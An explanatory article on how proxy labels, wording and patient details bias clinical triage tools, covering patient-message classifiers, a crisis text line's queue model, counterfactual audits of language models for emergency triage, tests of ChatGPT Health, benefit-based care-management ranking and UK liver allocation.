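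An earlier study of the same health system, *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language* (Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues, 2025), found that staff replied within one business day to 68.5% of threads from White patients, 65.7% from Black patients and 63.9% from Hispanic patients. After adjustment for clinic and other factors, the rates for Black and Hispanic patients were each 1.1 percentage points lower than for White patients, and controlling for topic barely changed this. The gap for Hispanic patients was 2.4 points before adjusting for clinic, so more than half of it came from differences between clinics, which better sorting within each inbox would not remove.

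Many patients never send messages, so a classifier trained on the inbox has no examples from them. Among patients who had a primary care visit in 2021, 44.4% of White patients sent a message that year, compared with 33.1% of Hispanic patients and 17.1% of patients who preferred Spanish.

### Training a classifier on those decisions

Suppose a health system trained a model to predict which messages its nurses forward to the doctor. If nurses are more likely to forward messages that are long or include a greeting by name, the model will give weight to both features. Because the nurses' decisions are the labels, a test on more of those decisions would score the model as correct when it repeated their habits.

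This would happen even if style didn't influence the nurses and only accompanied something else they noticed, such as severity. The model would then do little harm as long as style and severity stayed linked. It would still rank a patient too low if they described a serious symptom briefly, whereas a nurse who read the message could notice the symptom.

Medical Economics reports that Tang and colleagues see a risk that AI will carry the bias forward if it learns from the same data. They also suggest using AI to summarize a message's medical content and leave out its style. Portals could also give patients a form that asks what the symptom is, when it started and whether it is getting worse. This would make the arm message longer and the blister message calmer. It would also give a nurse better information, so it is worth trying whether or not style caused the gap.

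### What deployed classifiers count as correct

The health care organization Kaiser Permanente uses message classifiers widely. Its doctors' group in Southern California introduced the Smart Messaging Tool in March 2023. The tool sorts messages by topic and moves those that look medically serious to the top. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* reports 81% accuracy in an analysis of more than 3 million messages, compared with 44% when patients chose the urgency themselves. The developers chose to accept more false alarms for serious messages because missing one is worse than raising a false alarm.

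TechTarget does not specify what counted as a correct answer. If clinicians read a sample of messages and judged the symptoms, 81% is good evidence that the tool recognizes danger. If the standard was how staff had handled the messages, the figure partly measures how well the tool copies staff decisions. The figure also seems to cover both topic and urgency, and a question about medication is easier to recognize than a calm description of a stroke.

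The other main result, reported in The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top of*, is that the time clinicians took to receive and read serious messages fell from 22 hours to 5. (TechTarget describes this as the time to respond.) That would be a large benefit for someone with chest pain. But Kaiser also set up a central team of clinicians to answer messages, which could explain some of the improvement. And if the tool's flag determined which messages counted as serious, the average would leave out any dangerous message the tool missed.

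Khang Nguyen, a Kaiser physician and executive, gives the example of a patient who writes that they feel weak and can't move an arm. The patient may not realize how little time they have to reach an emergency room. The tool puts such a message first. So a classifier can learn to catch this symptom, at least when the patient describes it plainly.

The label used in Kaiser's Northern California system is better documented. Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024), in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System*, report that nurses with triage experience labelled more than 20,000 messages to train the system. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research adds that physicians helped, and that the labels identified urgent messages as well as topics. Labels made for this purpose are probably better than records of who forwarded what, because the nurses could concentrate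 on each message without a queue to clear. The style of a message could still have influenced how they labelled it.

Between April and August 2023, the system marked 359,144 of 4,709,261 messages (7.6%) as emergent, meaning staff should review them quickly. The published results cover how often it applied each label, but not how often the label was right.

Another hospital system leaves more of the choice to nurses. *Developing Artificial Intelligence to Help Prioritise Patient Portal Messages* describes the hospital system's model, which searches for phrases and symptoms associated with serious illness, such as chest pain. The result appears in a column beside each message, and nurses can sort the inbox by that column.

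### An urgency label made from a doctor's reply

Asking nurses to label thousands of messages is expensive, so researchers have looked for urgency labels in existing records. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, built a public test called PMR-Bench from 1,569 messages. For most of them, a language model assigned one of six urgency levels based on the clinician's reply. A message is level 1 if the clinician sent the patient to the emergency department and level 5 if the clinician recommended treatment at home.

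Of these messages, 1,121 came from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions, and 388 came from a large American hospital. The researchers wrote the other 60 and asked nurses and physicians to compare them in pairs, choosing the patient who should get care first. Two of these experts judged the same sample of 20 pairs and agreed on 17.

A clinician's advice is a better label than a record of forwarding, because it depends on what the clinician thought the patient should do. But it can also depend on what care is available. In the paper's examples, a message gets a level 3 if the doctor offers to see the patient tomorrow and a level 4 if the office has an opening next week. The same back pain could therefore get a less urgent label at a fully booked clinic. Access to care would then affect the label much as it affects medical spending.

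The method also requires a written reply. A nurse who reads about chest pain may call the patient instead of writing back, so some of the most urgent messages could be missing from the training data or carry a misleading label.

Gatto and colleagues use the levels to train models to decide which of two messages is more urgent. To sort an inbox of 30 messages, the model compares all 435 possible pairs and ranks the messages by how often and how clearly they win. The best model chose correctly in 88% of the Reddit pairs, 77% of the hospital pairs and 73% of the pairs that experts had compared directly. The expert part of the test had much less training data and also required the model to use medical records, so its lower score may not be due to the reply-based labels.

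The Reddit and hospital scores are probably higher than a clinic should expect. The researchers kept a pair only if a language model, prompted in two different ways, classified one patient as clearly more urgent based on the replies. This makes the answers more reliable but removes the close cases that a real inbox would contain.

The instructions to the models address the problem of the blister by stating that urgency "must be based on objective medical content, not tone", and they give health anxiety as an example of something that is not urgent. But a model trained further on labels from replies also learns from how clinicians responded. If clinicians gave more cautious advice to people who sounded frightened, those labels would work against the instruction.

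Ranking by urgency creates a separate risk for patients with minor problems, because new messages keep arriving and a low-ranked one could stay at the bottom indefinitely. Gatto and colleagues suggest that a working system should also take into account how long each message has waited.

### What a crisis line predicts

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, offers counselling by text message to people in distress. When it started in 2013, counsellors read the queue and decided by instinct whom to answer first, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster*. An algorithm now orders the queue. Crisis Text Line (2020) reported that texters who indicated a high risk of suicide reached a counsellor within 25 seconds on average.

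The charity has explained what an early version of the model learned from. After each conversation, the counsellor fills in a survey that includes the texter's level of risk. In Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the developers describe taking the first few messages from texters whom counsellors had rated high-risk and looking for features that set them apart. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a feature occurs in one group with how often it occurs overall:

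PMI = log₂ [P(feature | high-risk) ÷ P(feature)]

If a word appears in 1% of all opening messages but 4% of those from high-risk texters, its PMI is log₂ 4, or 2. A word equally common in both has a PMI of 0.

This method can find warning signs that a keyword list would omit. Experience Magazine reports that the names of some common painkillers were four times as likely as the word "suicide" to indicate a high-risk conversation. A texter who mentions one can therefore move to the front of the queue without expressing any emotion. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* gives a 2017 example in which the algorithm put a matter-of-fact message about an overdose at the top of the queue, and a counsellor answered within 20 seconds.

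The model was 90.2% accurate on more than 45,000 new conversations, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many texters were at imminent risk. A more informative result is that the model produced 52% fewer false alarms and missed 13% fewer cases than the charity's previous system.

In an interview quoted by Best Practice AI, Crisis Text Line also described a different target. It had looked for what texters say early in a conversation that is "indicative of an active rescue", meaning a call to the emergency services. Counsellors turn to a rescue when a texter is in imminent danger and they can't calm the situation. A texter in equal danger whom the counsellor calmed would have no rescue on record. A model trained on rescues would therefore treat similar texters as less urgent, even though a quick answer may help them most. This is an intervention effect, as when a nurse's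 visit prevents a readmission. The counsellor's rating avoids much of this problem if it reflects the danger at the start of the conversation.

The rating still depends on what a texter is willing to disclose. It also exists only for people who reached a counsellor, not for those who gave up while waiting. These accounts are several years old, and the charity may have changed its model since.

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*, describe a telehealth company's system with a similar purpose. It filters messages by keyword, then applies a logistic regression trained on 721 messages, 32% of which were potential crises. The filter reduces the number of messages the classifier has to process, but a message with none of the keywords never reaches the classifier, however good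 the training labels are.

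## Controlled tests of language models that rank patients

Mitchell Tang and colleagues had only the messages that patients had sent, so they could not fully separate how patients write from how ill they are. Researchers testing a language model can separate the two by giving it each case twice, changing one feature the second time, such as the patient's sex or tone, but not the medical facts. Each case is its own control, so differences in illness between groups can't explain a change in the model's recommendation.

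Most of these tests use general-purpose models that were not trained to predict a recorded triage outcome. These models usually have no proxy label to examine, so researchers look at how much they rely on proxy inputs and on wording.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* measures changes on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI):

shift = level after the change − level before it

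Level 5 is the least urgent, so a positive shift is under-triage and a negative shift is over-triage. An auditor needs to count the two separately, because a model that moved a tenth of patients down the list and another tenth up could have an average shift of zero.

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers either switch off this randomness or measure it. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) estimated that about 0.4% of answers changed when they repeated a case unchanged.

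### Doctors and models given the same rewrites

A model that changes its advice when a patient sounds more upset may be responding as a doctor would. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same rewritten cases to models and physicians. Their benchmark contains 6,232 scenarios, made from posts on a medical forum, messages from cancer patients and exam-style cases. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios, usually three per scenario. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

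Physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether they should manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral. Some rewrites swapped the patient's gender or removed it. Others changed the tone by adding intensifiers such as "really" and "very", or hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". The changes were small. In one example, a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after a sneeze now writes that they "really sometimes hurt".

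The correct answer was the physicians' majority vote on the original case. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians did, but its match rate fell by 10.1 percentage points when the tone became more vivid.

A more vivid description could be medically relevant, since pain that "really" hurts may be worse. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. The last column of the table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases across the four kinds of rewrite.

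| Rater | Accuracy on original cases | Change after rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |

Accuracy on the original cases did not predict stability well. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same accuracy on those cases, but Qwen's fell nearly four times as much as Llama's. MedGemma, the least accurate model, was the most stable.

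The comparison favors the physicians. The researchers kept only cases where the physicians' majority opinion had not changed, which left the physicians' accuracy little room to fall. They did not filter cases by whether the models' answers had changed. The table is therefore good evidence that these models change their advice when doctors collectively would not, but weaker evidence about how consistent an individual doctor's advice is.

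The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting often increased this tendency. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers are training models to be generally helpful and harmless rather than to weigh clinical trade-offs.

All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their results may not apply to current ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases, some of them atypical with misleading cues. The test is useful for measuring accuracy, but a wrong answer on an atypical case could come from either the cue or the unusual illness. Isolating the cue's effect requires testing the models on the same case without it.

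### When a changed answer is the right one

Different scores for a carefully matched pair don't by themselves show that a model has made a mistake. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* tested GPT-4o-mini with 32 kinds of added description, each in a positive and a negative version. For about three-quarters of them, the two versions led to significantly different urgency scores. But in one negative version the patient had left hospital within the past two weeks, and in another the patient had delayed care because of cost, and a nurse could reasonably treat both as warning signs.

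The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, but White patients in the records were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients at the same urgency level. Relying on ambulance arrival could therefore put White patients ahead of equally urgent Black patients, but ignoring it would discard useful information if people who come by ambulance are sicker than their vital signs suggest. How much the model should rely on it depends on how much it helps predict severity once the other facts are known.

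Some of the model's shifts are harder to defend, because certain descriptions moved the score in the same direction whether they were stated as true or false of the patient. If learning that something is true makes a patient seem sicker, learning that it is false should normally make the patient seem less sick.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, offer a way to distinguish justified from unjustified reliance on such fields. They simulated patients, so they knew what each field predicted. In the main test, a model saw two patients, each described by 12 numbers with medical-sounding names, and chose which should go first. Eight of the numbers determined the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies whose values shifted with a hidden group, and the researchers could set how much these added to risk. The prompt also contained 80 example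 patients with their risk scores.

The researchers then replaced one patient's four proxy inputs with the values that the patient would have had in the other group:

reliance = P(model picks the patient, group 1 values) − P(model picks the patient, group 0 values)

They made the same replacement for a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 examples. The regression's reliance on the proxy inputs shows roughly how much reliance the examples justify.

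When the proxy inputs predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them averaged zero, while the language models' reliance was about 21 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. As Wu and Xiao made the inputs more informative, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, but the language models' reliance barely changed. For each point that the regression gained, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen gained an average of 0.05. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 0.28 in a repeated test, with a wide margin of error.

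DeepSeek's results show why the comparison is necessary. Its reliance was 24 points when it should have been about zero, and 21 points when the regression's reliance was 23. An audit that recorded only changed answers would rate the model about the same in both situations, even though nearly all the reliance was a mistake in the first and about right in the second.

### Levels and codes

The models may have treated higher numbers as a sign of greater need. To test this, Wu and Xiao divided each uninformative proxy input into four bands and showed the bands either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contain the same information.

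| Model | Reliance with levels | Reliance with codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the levels, though DeepSeek's interval includes zero. This matters in practice because hospital records can contain ordered measures, such as neighbourhood deprivation scores and income bands, which often differ by race. A hospital could easily repeat the test by replacing the levels with codes and checking whether the ranking changes.

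Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real diabetes records. Swapping the type of insurer and the source of admission for values typical of another racial group changed its choices by only about 0.2 points on average. But in a separate test where Medicaid coverage did predict risk, changing a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points, when the correct change was 10.4.

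A hospital would be unlikely to ask a language model to infer a formula from 80 rows of numbers, as the simulation did. Sonnet did this poorly, with a ranking error 27.8 points higher than the regression's, and some of the unjustified reliance may come from this difficulty. Wu and Xiao did not test people, who might also assume that higher values on a scale mean greater need.

A hospital that copied the method would have no true risk score, so it would have to fit its regression to a proxy label. If that label were spending, a model whose scores depended on insurance status as heavily as spending did would pass the comparison.

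### Testing ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on symptoms and how soon to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it two days later in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. Testing all 60 versions with each of the 16 combinations of these factors gave 960 responses.

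ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians decided which answers were acceptable. They allowed only one answer in half of the written cases and two neighbouring answers in the rest.

When the only acceptable answer was the emergency department, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%). When patients could safely stay at home, it recommended more urgent care than they needed in 65% of responses. It was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency.

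The 52% figure comes from only two conditions. In a supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. They later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and the tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the six conditions gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies among its users, because the mix of conditions is arbitrary. The results better support the finding that it recognized textbook emergencies but often missed one that was still developing.

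### A friend's opinion, race and blood tests

Comments from other people had the clearest effect. In cases with two acceptable answers, 32 of 240 responses shifted when the patient mentioned such a comment, for example a friend saying the problem was nothing serious, compared with 8 of 240 when the patient didn't. The reported odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). It comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and an odds ratio calculated from the raw counts is about 4.5.

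The paper's abstract describes these comments as playing down the symptoms, but according to its methods section, some were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 shifts, with or without a comment, were towards less urgent care. With a comment, 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable to the physicians. In cases with one correct answer, comments had no significant effect on under-triage. A friend's opinion therefore influenced the tool mainly in cases where the right answer was already debatable.

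Neither race nor sex had a significant effect, but the test could not rule out an important one. Among the urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and White patients in 14.3%. The data are compatible with a true difference from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. The prompts also mentioned race only when the patient was Black, so the test compared prompts that stated a race with prompts that stated none.

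The most worrying change came from adding normal blood test results, which were irrelevant, to a message from a patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none when it also included the test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested additional suicidal patients and concluded that the banner appeared more reliably at lower risk. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because one of the seven scenarios produced 23 of the 41 banners. However, the results are strong evidence that the banner appears inconsistently, since 10 of the 14 written versions never produced it.

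### Criticism and retests

The journal published its referees' comments with replies from Ramaswamy and colleagues. One referee pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and that the 960 responses were weaker evidence than they seemed because most variations hardly affected the answers. Another argued that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that the tool is free and available at any hour, and that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals. They agreed that patients would not normally ask for a single-letter answer.

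OpenAI made a similar objection. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the tool is designed for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prompt required the tool to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format affected the result. They gave the published cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The table shows the results for the four written emergencies that the 52% figure is based on.

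| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style | A letter | 21% |

In free text, the models often told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or they couldn't take one. The scale had no option for this advice. Two language models that scored the answers put it under "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as under-triage. Most of these apparent failures were conditional plans, and a physician who reviewed two of them considered both safe.

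The answer format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. Both Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first argued that natural conversation improves triage but withdrew that general claim after the later tests.

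These results give reason to doubt the 52% figure, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health performs better than reported, because the study did not test it. The six models correctly handled the asthma case with measurements in all 12 runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health got it wrong in 13 of 16 variants. The models had difficulty with the asthma case without measurements in every format, but the reviewing physician doubted that it required the emergency department. Some of the reported error may therefore reflect disagreement among doctors about the correct answer.

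### Emergency records with one detail changed

Tests based on emergency department records include many more cases, so they can detect smaller effects. Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 records from a Boston hospital. Five models changed the ESI level in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs.

Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer most often, but it under-triaged men and women almost equally, so it is mainly unstable rather than biased against one sex. DeepSeek-V3.1 is biased against women, giving the woman the less urgent level about 2.15 times as often as the man.

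DeepSeek's scores were nevertheless almost equally well calibrated for men and women when Young and Matthews compared them with hospital admissions. A model can be well calibrated and still score two versions of the same patient differently, because calibration compares group averages among real patients. Admission is also the hospital's decision, so a bias against admitting women could make lower scores for them look correct.

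These results make it less reassuring that the test of ChatGPT Health found no significant sex effect. Young and Matthews cite a French study of more than 150,000 admissions in which a model gave the female version of a case a less urgent score about 2.1% more often. ChatGPT Health under-triaged women 2.7 percentage points more often than men, but the test had only 112 responses for each sex, too few to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

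Removing the patient's name, age and sex cut the rate at which Gemini-3-Flash's answers changed between two versions of a case from 11.7% to 0.5%. A drop was almost guaranteed, because the two versions then contain the same text. The 2.3% fall in the model's agreement with the hospital's own triage levels is more informative, because it shows that hiding these details reduced accuracy only slightly by that standard. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced agreement for all five and made four of them less stable.

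*Counterfactual Auditing* adds one detail at a time to 352 children's emergency cases, for example that the family needs an interpreter, has no insurance or arrived when the department was crowded. The instructions told the ten models to ignore such details, but Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 16.02% of the time. After further training on triage cases, the rate fell to 5.27%, lower than for several larger models.

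That training used levels that nurses had assigned, so this model does have a proxy label. The test shows that the model became less sensitive to added phrases, but it can't show whether the model also learned the nurses' mistakes.

A model can easily be stable without being right. One that assigned every patient to level 3 would pass all these tests. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) reports a less extreme case in its comparison of two triage tools for patients. The more rule-based tool was more consistent, but the other chose the correct ESI level more often and under-triaged fewer patients.

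### From written cases to patients

Nurses learn the facts of a case by asking questions, rather than all at once as in a written case. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 475 conversations between nurses and patients, shown a portion at a time. A language model generated most of the conversations, and clinicians wrote 50. The models picked out relevant facts from the later portions, but they gave the correct triage level a lower probability as the conversation continued. They also favoured the middle of the scale, which fits ChatGPT Health's poorer results at both ends.

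Tests that use records of real visits avoid invented cases, but the records usually contain a clinician's account of the problem. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) used notes from 228,104 children's visits and asked GPT-5-mini which of two children needed care more urgently. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better when the children differed more in urgency.

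Patients' own descriptions are often incomplete. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested how well models sort 300 real online questions into four levels of urgency. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a macro-F1 of 0.475 out of 1. This score averages performance across the four levels, so rare emergencies count as much as common minor problems. The test included only small models, and larger ones might do better.

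Bean and colleagues randomly assigned adults to use either a language model or their usual sources to decide what to do about a medical scenario. The model gave good advice when it received the scenario directly. According to Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, its accuracy fell dramatically when participants supplied the information. Some left out details or misread the answer, and the model sometimes focused on a single term.

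Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude from such evidence that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to do better with real patients than with their tidy cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real conversation lets the model ask for missing information. Both effects are plausible, and a written case with a single answer can't show which is larger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing models in longer conversations with scripted patient replies, which would keep the cases comparable while letting the model ask questions.

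Even that test would measure only the model's recommendation. In a hospital, a nurse may overrule the model, and a change of one ESI level may move a patient past twenty others or none. None of these experiments measured waiting times or harm to patients. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health quoted in Advisory Board (2026), argues that such tools need a controlled trial before they influence serious decisions. A trial could compare waiting times and missed emergencies with and without the model, including among patients it ranked low.

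## Changing the target: predicted benefit, unmet need and several outcomes at once

Most of the systems described so far rank people by how badly off they are or soon will be. Changing the hospital algorithm's target from cost to illness made it better at this, but a ranking by illness does not show whose health a care programme would improve. A programme with few places may do more good by starting with people who are less ill but easier to help.

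### Risk and benefit

Suppose a nurse can look after ten patients for a year, but twenty are eligible. Ten have advanced heart failure, which will put most of them in hospital whatever the nurse does. The other ten have just started insulin and find the doses confusing.

| Patients | Chance of admission without the nurse | Chance with the nurse | Benefit | Admissions prevented if all ten enrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
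| Advanced heart failure | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| New to insulin | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2 |

Ranking by risk gives all ten places to the heart failure patients and prevents 0.4 admissions on average, while ranking by predicted benefit gives the places to the insulin patients and prevents 2. A more accurate risk model would not help, because the percentages in the table are already exact.

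Write Y(0) for what happens to a person without help, Y(1) for what happens with it, and X for the person's record:

risk = E[Y(0) | X]

benefit = E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

Benefit is therefore risk multiplied by the fraction of that risk that help removes. If the fraction were the same for everyone, ranking people by risk or by benefit would give the same order. Here it is 5% for heart failure and 50% for insulin. Benefit still can't exceed risk, so a person with a 2% chance of admission can gain at most 2 percentage points.

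Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because each patient either gets help or doesn't, so no patient's record contains both Y(0) and Y(1). Benefit also depends on the outcome chosen. The nurse might spare the heart failure patients a great deal of pain and worry, which a count of admissions wouldn't measure.

### How a causal forest estimates benefit

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, estimated benefit with a causal forest. An ordinary decision tree divides past patients into groups using facts in their records, such as whether they take more than five medicines. It uses the facts that best separate patients with good outcomes from those with bad ones. A causal tree uses the facts that best separate patients whom the programme helped a lot from those it helped little.

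Within each final group, the tree compares people who took part with people who didn't. Suppose a group contains 50 similar patients. The 20 who took part averaged 0.2 emergency visits over the following months, while the other 30 averaged 0.5. The estimated benefit for that group is 0.3 fewer visits per patient. A causal forest grows many such trees, each on a random part of the data. To score a new patient, the forest gives the most weight to past patients who often land in the same groups as the new patient.

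This works only if the 20 participants resemble the 30 others. Sheth and colleagues used a "doubly robust" version, which also models each patient's chance of taking part and expected number of visits, and uses both to correct the comparison. The estimate holds if either model is right. Using training data from four months of 2024, they compared patients who had completed at least one meeting with programme staff with patients who had not. But the correction can only use what is in the record. Someone with a working phone and a settled home is easier to meet and may also be less likely to end up in an emergency room. If the record doesn't show this, the forest's estimate of the programme's benefit will wrongly include the difference.

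The researchers report 80% accuracy in predicting reductions in visits. Nobody can observe an individual patient's reduction, so the figure can't be a simple count of correct predictions. Their calibration test is easier to interpret. When patients were grouped into tenths by predicted benefit, the predicted and observed reductions matched closely, with a slope of 1.08, where 1 would be perfect. But if the observed reductions also came from comparing participants with non-participants, confounding would affect both the predicted and the observed reductions.

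### A switch at some clinics in Washington State

Waymark, the care management company, sends community health workers, pharmacists and therapists to Medicaid patients of Providence, a health system in Washington State. From May to August 2024, all the clinics in the study ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission. In September, one group of clinics switched to ranking by predicted benefit. Both groups drew only on the 30% of patients at highest risk, so the study compares two ways of ordering high-risk patients. Staff received a new list each month and did not know which method had produced it.

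The study followed 9,266 patients, about half in each group of clinics. Before the switch, both groups had about 188 emergency visits and admissions per 1,000 member-months (a member-month is one person enrolled for one month). Sheth and colleagues used difference-in-differences, as in the Allegheny study of racial gaps. The clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits and admissions per 1,000 member-months than expected (95% confidence interval 72 to 113), a drop of about half. Admissions alone were 15.6 lower than the expected 28.1.

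The two methods picked very different people from the high-risk group, with an overlap of only 20.4% between the top thirds of their rankings. If that means a fifth of one list also appeared on the other, the overlap is smaller than the third expected from two unrelated rankings, so the forest tended to favour patients at lower risk. Two physicians who reviewed the lists found that the benefit ranking prioritised people with newer diagnoses and fewer other illnesses, but more denied prescriptions, missed medication and new problems such as a recent loss of reliable food. The risk ranking prioritised people with many chronic conditions and a long history of hospital use. Unlike ten years of heart disease, a denied prescription is a problem that a pharmacist can often fix, so the pattern makes sense.

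The size of the effect is harder to believe. Only 2,845 patients, or 31%, completed a meeting with programme staff. Among them, the estimated drop was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months. If the programme affects only the patients its staff meet, the overall drop should be about 64 (31% of 208.4), but the estimate was 92.4. The other 28 would have to come from patients whom staff never met. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the mismatch, or something else may have been reducing visits at the clinics that switched.

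Providence and Waymark chose the clinics together, not at random but according to how ready the clinics were and whether they had enough past outreach data for the forest. A clinic that is ready for a new system may be improving in other ways too. Sheth and colleagues found no similar change among lower-risk patients, which is evidence against a general improvement at those clinics, but not against one aimed at high-risk patients. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain away the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinic and the number of visits by a ratio of 1.5. They treat this as reassuring, but a ratio of 1.5 is not very large.

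Four of the five authors work for Waymark and hold stock options in it. Health plans pay the company a share of the savings when emergency visits and admissions fall, so the study's main outcome is also the basis of Waymark's income.

That outcome is also a proxy label. When someone makes no visit, a pharmacist may have prevented a crisis, or the person may have stayed at home with chest pain. The study can't distinguish the two because it has no blood pressure readings, deaths or other direct measure of health. A forest trained on visits will also favour people whose visits are easiest to prevent, and it counts a visit for a migraine the same as one for a stroke.

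The results by race are also uncertain. The estimated reduction was 106.1 visits for White patients and 64.7 (confidence interval 15 to 114) for Black patients. Sheth and colleagues report no difference between groups, but the data are compatible with a large one.

The study gives good reason to think that a care programme does not always help the sickest patients most, but weaker reason to expect visits to halve. Randomly assigning clinics to the two rankings would resolve much of the doubt without denying anyone the existing service.

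### Livers and a five-year horizon

The United Kingdom already ranks people for liver transplants by predicted benefit. Since 2018, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the organ donation service has matched livers from deceased donors to the adults most likely to benefit nationally, instead of by region. A formula called the Transplant Benefit Score ranks the waiting list each time a liver becomes available. The British Liver Trust explains that the score depends on both the donor and the patient, so it changes with each liver, and that the person with the highest score gets the offer if their doctors think the liver is suitable.

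The score estimates how much of the next five years a patient would live through with the transplant, and subtracts the same estimate without it. Years of life are much closer to what patients want than a count of emergency visits. The five-year limit, however, makes the score a proxy for the full benefit, and an uneven one. Here are three invented patients:

| Patient | Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
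|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 62, liver failing | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 10 |
| Aged 30, liver failing | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 30 |
| Aged 50, early liver cancer | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 12 |

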